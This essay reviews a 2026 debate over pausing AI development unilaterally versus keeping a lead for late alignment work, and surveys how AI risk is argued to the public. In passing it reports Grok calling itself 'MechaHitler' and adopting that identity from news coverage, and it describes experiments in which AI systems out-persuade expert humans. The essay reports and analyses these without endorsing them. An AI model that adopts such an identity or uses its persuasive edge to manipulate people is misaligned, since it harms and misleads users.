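The November dispute began on 31 October 2026, when the essayist Scott Alexander posted *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a long defence of an unfashionable fallback. The essay sorts several plans by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, into two broad kinds.

Plan A is a global pause on AI development, which he hopes would last decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on raising human intelligence, or governments would strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

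Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause. If the leading companies take alignment seriously, they stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless competitor allows. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before the competitor catches up. The lead might be six months for one company or two months for a pair. Alexander wants them to save it for the end because they could then do the research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Plan C therefore relies on the method that Yudkowsky and Bensinger attacked in February. Bostrom's timetable, which moves quickly and then pauses briefly, is similar. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that can't get a pause in time.

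He complains that other people who fear AI are abandoning this fallback. Until about 2023, he writes, most of them thought a global pause unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into Plan A once ChatGPT got the public's attention. But he believes newcomers now either haven't heard of Plan C or take it for an accelerationist trick. He calls the view that has replaced it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under SURA as he defines it, every safety-minded company must stop whether or not its rivals do, safety-minded employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China races on. It includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

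Mowshowitz answered two days later in a separate post rather than in Rhetorical Innovation. That week's regular issue, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), put further responses under their own heading, "Against Against Sura", directly above the section.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is less harsh than its title. Mowshowitz starts from the obvious thought that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, ideally while telling everyone else to stop too, unless they have a very good reason not to. But he agrees that the world as a whole should pursue Plan A and prepare for Plan C. He also accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A is the best option but probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives involve Plan C.

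Alexander and Mowshowitz differ mainly over the effect of one more resignation or public warning. Alexander thinks such acts sacrifice Plan C for little or no improvement in the chance of Plan A. Mowshowitz replies that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure. He also thinks people who quit the big laboratories while raising the alarm obviously do some good.

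He is probably right about a single resignation, which does a large company little harm and can make headlines. Alexander's worry is harder to dismiss when many people follow the same rule. The employees most likely to obey a moral demand to quit are the ones who care most about safety, and Plan C depends on those people still working at the company when it has to decide whether to give up its lead.

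### A pause with a way back

Both men were arguing about a pause that continues whatever rivals do. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate as a safety method, thought this was the wrong version to discuss. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one that a company could actually adopt. The company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

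Irving argues that stopping alone is in one way easier than stopping together, because a company can define the pause to suit its own teams and adjust the definition later as others join. He also disputes Alexander's view that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause unconditionally. A company that makes a conditional promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and he says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. This is a good point, but it also applies to his own proposal, since a company that has paused must use similar evidence to decide when to start again.

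Alexander's main charge doesn't apply to Irving's pause, which includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. But a company with a six-month lead that pauses for two months to find out whether anyone will follow has only four left for Plan C. That may be worthwhile if there is a fair chance of a much longer general pause, but not if rivals are certain to use the two months to catch up.

### Whether the careful company deserves to win

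Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the morality of Plan C more than to its tactics. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he argued from Alexander's earlier essays. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he recalls Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right.

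Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test. He writes that, without its careful tone, it amounts to the plan of the American nationalists who want to dominate AI, because both groups say that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they must therefore get there first. Any company can say this about itself. He also suspects that in many conflicts both sides have equally good grounds for believing they are right, so someone who sets out to win at all costs does harm even with the best intentions. He blames a change in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles, which used to seek broad coalitions and now favor small ones. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

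The comparison is a little unfair, since Alexander's first choice is a global pause and the nationalists don't want one. But Buterin is right to worry about the incentive Plan C creates. The plan works better with a longer lead, so a company preparing for it has a reason to speed up now, before anyone knows whether Plan A has failed.

Ben Pace quotes Alexander's answer, and disagrees with it, in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander conceded that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he rejected the idea that people should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out mid-race. He hates war but wouldn't tell Ukrainians to desert. He would like a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should give up its own while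 its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible, but stays on it to avoid leaving it to bad people.

Pace offered different comparisons. In one, Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a second group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the second group or arrest its members too? In another, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor and promise to make it safe once everybody has joined.

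The Mexican example assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, but Plan C is meant for a world in which nobody can stop the careless companies. The social network is a better comparison because the product kills people whoever owns it. Alexander's examples mostly lack that feature. Ukraine is safer if its own army wins, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing one, but Plan C ends with the company releasing its superintelligence. His analogies hold only if the careful company is much less likely than its rivals to lose control of what it builds. The argument therefore returns to whether a few months of alignment research, done largely by AI, would be enough.

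### What would settle the SURA dispute

The disagreement is over whether a safety-minded company should keep its lead for the final months or give some of it up early in the hope of getting everyone to stop. The length of the lead matters a great deal. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the LessWrong writer CA23 thinks Anthropic is already following something like Plan C. CA23 believes the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to have less than a month of lead to use. If that is right, Plan C would give researchers only a few weeks to solve a problem they have failed to solve for years.

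The AI Futures Project, whose plans Alexander had sorted, now favors stopping first. Lifland (2026) sets out its position in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to an essay by Amodei, who had called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is close to Irving's proposal applied to a country, and it keeps a fallback of the kind Alexander wants.

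How much time a company can gain by slowing down alone can also be partly calculated. Anthropic had committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to speed up its AI research. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that if it kept this up throughout AI's takeoff, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates this. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

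On these estimates, a company that slows down alone gains very little time, so most of the benefit has to come from others following. Anthropic's waiting period will be a small test of whether they do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but he noted that OpenAI wants to pace its work too. Irving's case for going first gets stronger if competitors adopt waiting periods of their own. If they instead use Anthropic's two weeks to catch up, the lead will shrink, and Alexander will have better grounds for saving what remains of it.

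## How to argue about AI risk, and whether it persuades

The people who argued over SURA already believed superintelligence might kill everyone. A good part of Rhetorical Innovation is about how to talk to the many people who doubt this or have never thought much about it.

### Letters, comparisons and senators

Rob Bensinger's letter to his friends and family is the most personal attempt at persuasion. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, it passes on a recent essay by Matt Shumer along with Bensinger's own account of where AI stands. A letter has some advantages over a public post, because the reader knows the writer and can ask questions in private. But a reader who trusts Bensinger learns mainly that he is worried, and still can't easily tell whether he is right.

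The comparison with Tolkien's ring, in the same issue, is much shorter. In *The Lord of the Rings* the ring gives its owner enormous power and corrupts him. Boromir, a brave soldier whose city is under attack, wants to use it against the enemy and tries to seize it. A user called Librarianshipwreck wrote that everyone thinks they are Boromir and is confident they can use the ring for good, but it has to be thrown into the fires of Mount Doom. Another user, Yanco, said the opposite, that everyone thinks they are *not* Boromir and could handle what he couldn't.

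Yanco's version is better, because few people see themselves as the man who failed. It conveys that good intentions don't protect anyone, and that a decent person with an urgent cause may be the easiest to tempt. Vitalik Buterin's complaint about Plan C is similar, but this version is simple enough for a child to follow. The ring also has a will of its own, so it is a fair analogy for a misaligned AI.

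But Tolkien tells his readers most of what people dispute about AI. In the book nobody can use the ring safely, whereas nobody knows whether people could align a superintelligence. There is only one such ring, and destroying it ends the danger it poses. A government that deleted every copy of an AI model would still have to deal with the chips, the published research and the people who know how to build another. The ring also has no ordinary version that helps people with everyday tasks, such as doing their taxes. The ending is awkward too for anyone who wants companies to give up AI voluntarily, because Frodo carries the ring to the volcano and then refuses to throw it in. It falls into the fire only because Gollum, who also wants it, bites it off his hand and slips.

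A politician's warning reaches people who would never read a letter from Bensinger. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, said that people might be unable to control AI and that it might control them. In *AI #125*, in July 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that this was presumably the rhetorical quote of the week, but that it still understated the danger somewhat.

In the original interview, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, Sanders called the question of who benefits from AI "the most important issue" and talked mostly about wages, working hours and loneliness. He attributed the fear of losing control of AI to "very, very knowledgeable people", one of whom he had spoken to that day. He said he tended to agree with those who expect massive job losses, but he reported the doomsday scenario without quite endorsing it. The version in *AI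 #125* changes a word, drops the clause about that day's conversation without marking the cut, and moves the economics after the doomsday passage, with the comment that Sanders "also wants other things". It preserves Sanders's meaning but makes his main concern look like an afterthought.

He has since gone much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that he had announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, and described him as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. His op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) introduces the subject with HAL, the computer that rebels against its crew in the film *2001*. HAL conveys loss of control more directly than the ring does, but it is an odd choice for someone who had told Gizmodo that this was not science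 fiction. The film is also partly reassuring, because a surviving astronaut switches HAL off.

The campaigners Holly Elmore and Connor Leahy argued, in passages Mowshowitz collected in *AI #125*, that playing down the stakes is usually a mistake and that people respond well to the plain truth. Mowshowitz agreed, and elsewhere in the issue he disagreed with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about how vivid a warning should be. Shlegeris imagined someone warning about the war on terror with pictures like those from Abu Ghraib, the prison where American soldiers abused Iraqi prisoners. He thought audiences would have found this needlessly lurid but would have accepted a plain sentence about badly trained and supervised staff. Mowshowitz replied that the plain sentence would have dramatically understated what happened, and that any forecast vivid enough to convey it would also have been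 called lurid. Mowshowitz is right about the understatement, but he has the benefit of hindsight. An audience that hears ten lurid forecasts can't tell which will come true, and pictures make a forecast more memorable without making it more likely.

Tyler Cowen would prefer fewer warnings. He argued that warnings of doom could teach AIs to behave badly, much as news coverage had influenced Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" that July, and a later version found the coverage online and concluded that its name was Hitler. Mowshowitz admitted that this was a real problem, but thought it was a terrible plan to depend on hiding the truth from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared it to building an airplane that searches the internet and explodes if anyone has called it unsafe, then blaming the critics.

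### False claims and useful allies

The best example in *AI #156 Part 2* of a popular complaint about AI that Zvi Mowshowitz considers false concerns water. Andy Masley leads a Washington group that belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He worries about AI risk, yet Jasmine Sun credited him with the AI industry's best rebuttal of the claim that ChatGPT is draining the Amazon. In February he complained about a video, with 72,000 likes, of a couple whose groundwater had dried up, which the person sharing it blamed on AI. Masley said that construction debris from a data center had caused the problem, and that the center didn't use local groundwater and hadn't been turned on yet.

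Even by his account, the couple had a real grievance against the builders. Someone can correct the claim about AI's water use without defending the data center, but a correction that doesn't mention the debris will sound like a defense.

The argument for joining forces with AI's other opponents, or at least for not correcting their mistakes, is partly that there is strength in numbers and partly that people who fear extinction get nothing in return for defending the industry against false claims. Mowshowitz complained that "ruthless liars" had convinced many lawmakers that fear of extinction was a marketing stunt, while people who had that fear were rushing to defend data centers. He also quoted Nathan Calvin's dismay at how much a political fund tied to OpenAI, Andreessen's firm and the software company Palantir was spending against Alex Bores, a politician with a moderate AI platform.

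Mowshowitz asked how much bad faith it takes before someone should "stop advocating for the locally correct answer". He thought some such calculation was right and that nobody should forgo it in politics forever, but he added, "I'm very much not there. But one has to wonder." He was asking whether to stop correcting falsehoods, which is less drastic than spreading them. He rejects violence without hesitation. In April 2026, he titled a post in *Don't Worry About the Vase* "Political Violence Is Never Acceptable", and its subtitle ruled out threats as well.

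Yglesias (2026), in *Trying to convince people you're right is underrated*, gives a practical reason to keep correcting false claims. Nobody can check every contested claim about AI, so people have to choose whom to trust. Many trust whoever shares their side. He considers this a mistake, because a huge share of people who hold any popular view reason badly. He would instead judge people by whether they casually say things that are easy to disprove. His example was conservatives who claimed that those worried about AI were the same people as the "climate doomers" and anti-nuclear activists. Failing this test hurts people who warn about superintelligence more than it hurts most campaigners, because they are asking the public to act on a danger it can't yet see. If they repeat nonsense about water, listeners have a good reason to ignore the rest of what they say.

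But an alliance doesn't have to rest on the false claims. Bores's platform, which Zvi Mowshowitz thought mostly solid, would monitor data centers' water use and require independent safety testing of the most advanced AI. A voter who is wrong about the water can support it alongside one who fears extinction, and the monitoring would help show who was right about the water. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow, who posts as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), seeks a bargain with people who fear extinction that doesn't require either side to pretend to agree. He first admits that he doesn't think AI is intelligent, or that current techniques will make it so, and that he considers their worry "at best a distraction".

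By the midterm elections of November 2026, a coalition of this kind had formed. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, agrees with *Politico* that "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" had united against the AI companies and their data centers. But he is furious that the magazine's headline called the winners "AI doomers", whom he considers the bad guys.

### "Safety", "doomer" and "AI is different"

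Jarvis, a journalist and media critic, argues that AI's leading technologists and investors give everyday words private meanings to confuse the public. By "future", he writes, ordinary people mean next year, the next election or perhaps the next generation, while the "cultists" mean a time when 10⁵⁴ descendants might exist, many of them as software. He says they have done the same to "safety". Mowshowitz complained of nearly the opposite in 2023, saying that other people had taken the name "AI safety" from those worried about extinction. Whoever started it, the term is now ambiguous. It covers both a law that protects children from chatbots and a law that stops an AI from escaping its makers' control, though passing one does little to achieve the other's purpose.

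Jarvis is less convincing about "doomers", whom he defines as people who say their own technology could doom humanity and who therefore want unfettered control over it. He names Yudkowsky as their main prophet, but he also says Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped. He is using the same word for companies that want control over AI and for a critic who wants to deny them that control.

Others suspect that talk of doom is advertising. The philosopher Jeff Sebo mocked that theory by introducing Sanders's warning as the work of a "noted capitalist libertarian". People with nothing to sell, such as Sanders, also give the warning, though his informants in the industry may have had a stake in it.

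In a post that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #125*, Brendan McCord complained that people on every side of the AI debate sound inhuman. He said the builders talk of people as utility factories, while the worriers reduce human good to bare survival or to sums of pleasure and pain. Mowshowitz conceded that the pattern was "not great", but answered that most of the worriers he knows think hard about what they value, and that someone facing extinction may reasonably deal with survival first.

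The linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that using one name for protein-folding, chess and translation programs is part of a marketing pitch, because it suggests a single technology that can learn anything, when each system serves its own purpose. She is right that we can infer little about chatbots from success at protein folding. But her objection has become much weaker for the systems Mowshowitz fears, because a single language model can now translate, write software and do advanced mathematics.

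Comparisons can hide assumptions too. Someone who likens the war in Ukraine to 1939 will want to stop the aggressor early, while someone who likens it to 1914 will fear escalation, so the choice of comparison more or less decides the policy. Critics of the case for AI risk add that its defenders reject comparisons whenever they are inconvenient. If a critic points out that electricity took decades to spread, defenders answer that superintelligence is different, and if he names an obstacle, they say a clever enough machine would get around it. The critics object that since nobody has specified the machine, defenders can claim it differs from any precedent in whatever way suits their argument, and no fact about present AI counts against it.

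That complaint is fair when someone says only "AI is different." A better reply would be specific about which difference matters. Electricity never did the mental work of an engineer, so we can't use its history to predict whether AI will do all of that work. This claim can be tested, because the difference would look much smaller if AI research still needed people at every important step after years of further progress.

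People who fear AI also use precedents when it helps their case. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark cited the history of weapons, which went from sticks to guns to bombs and could kill dozens, then hundreds, then millions. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned against such rules of thumb because they are easy to understand and can easily mislead. A commenter pointed out that Tegmark had used one himself, and thought such rules were pretty much unavoidable when discussing an event this speculative.

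### Whether arguments move people

Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The audience voted before and after, and the skeptics won by gaining a few points, although most of the audience still sided with Tegmark and Bengio. A change that small is weak evidence about the arguments. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the total, and the vote covered only four speakers on one evening, with an audience that had chosen to attend.

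Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagree about almost everything else here, but both distrust public debates. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) challenged Pinker to one. Pinker declined because he considered debates confrontational rather than truth-seeking, and Alexander agreed. They continued the exchange in print, and in November Pinker (2026) discussed "the difference between AI safety and AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

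Mowshowitz doesn't expect arguments to convert people quickly. His teaser for the Rhetorical Innovation section of *AI #132 Part 2* was "Listening does not accomplish what you might hope." In spring 2026 he wrote in *AI #162* that people were slow to change their minds and that everyone was "doomed to repeat certain motions quite a few more times".

Experiments on other subjects are more encouraging. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in which AI systems competed with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AIs persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AIs seem to have won by producing more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited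 to human writing speed and length. In another test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

If information is what persuades, a long talk with Bensinger should be more persuasive than a joke about Boromir. But this research didn't test warnings about superintelligence, and success in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that AIs in the same study moved opinions about five points more than the experts did, but argues that nobody can find a comparable effect outside such studies. People in an experiment have agreed to sit through the conversation, while someone scrolling through X can stop reading after a few words and will soon see the opposite view.

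Opinion polls can't settle whether these arguments persuade people. If worry about AI rose over a year in which Rhetorical Innovation appeared every week, a national average couldn't separate the column's effect from the effects of stronger models, fears about jobs and politicians' speeches. Axios noted that Sanders announced his ban on the same day that OpenAI released its Astra model, so a poll the following week would have reflected both events. Public unease may also come first and prompt politicians and journalists to take up a warning. And some respondents who say they worry about AI may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than the dangers these arguments describe.

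To isolate the effect of an argument, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the letter, the ring comparison or an unrelated text, and question them again weeks later. Arguments may have contributed to Sanders's change between 2025 and 2026, since he had been phoning experts, but he was also watching the products improve.

### Posts from X as evidence

Most of what Mowshowitz quotes comes from X, and a post there can't show how common a view is or how strongly anyone holds it. Likes don't help much, because liking a post takes no effort and people can spread a video they are laughing at. Mowshowitz himself worried in *AI #125* that parts of the site were "essentially psyop operations" (organised attempts at manipulation) and concluded that "curation is crucial".

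Because Zvi Mowshowitz curates the debate, though, readers see it through his choices. His selection of voices in *AI #156 Part 2* lends some support to the reader who found him scornful of populists. He quotes AI researchers there at length, while the populists appear mainly through Sun's report and the post about the couple's well, which he included because Masley was debunking it.

X is still worth reading closely. Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI after a year there, wrote in 2025 that the company pays a lot of attention to the site, and that someone there will probably read and consider any viral post about OpenAI. A clever post may therefore influence the people building AI even if hardly anyone else agrees with it.
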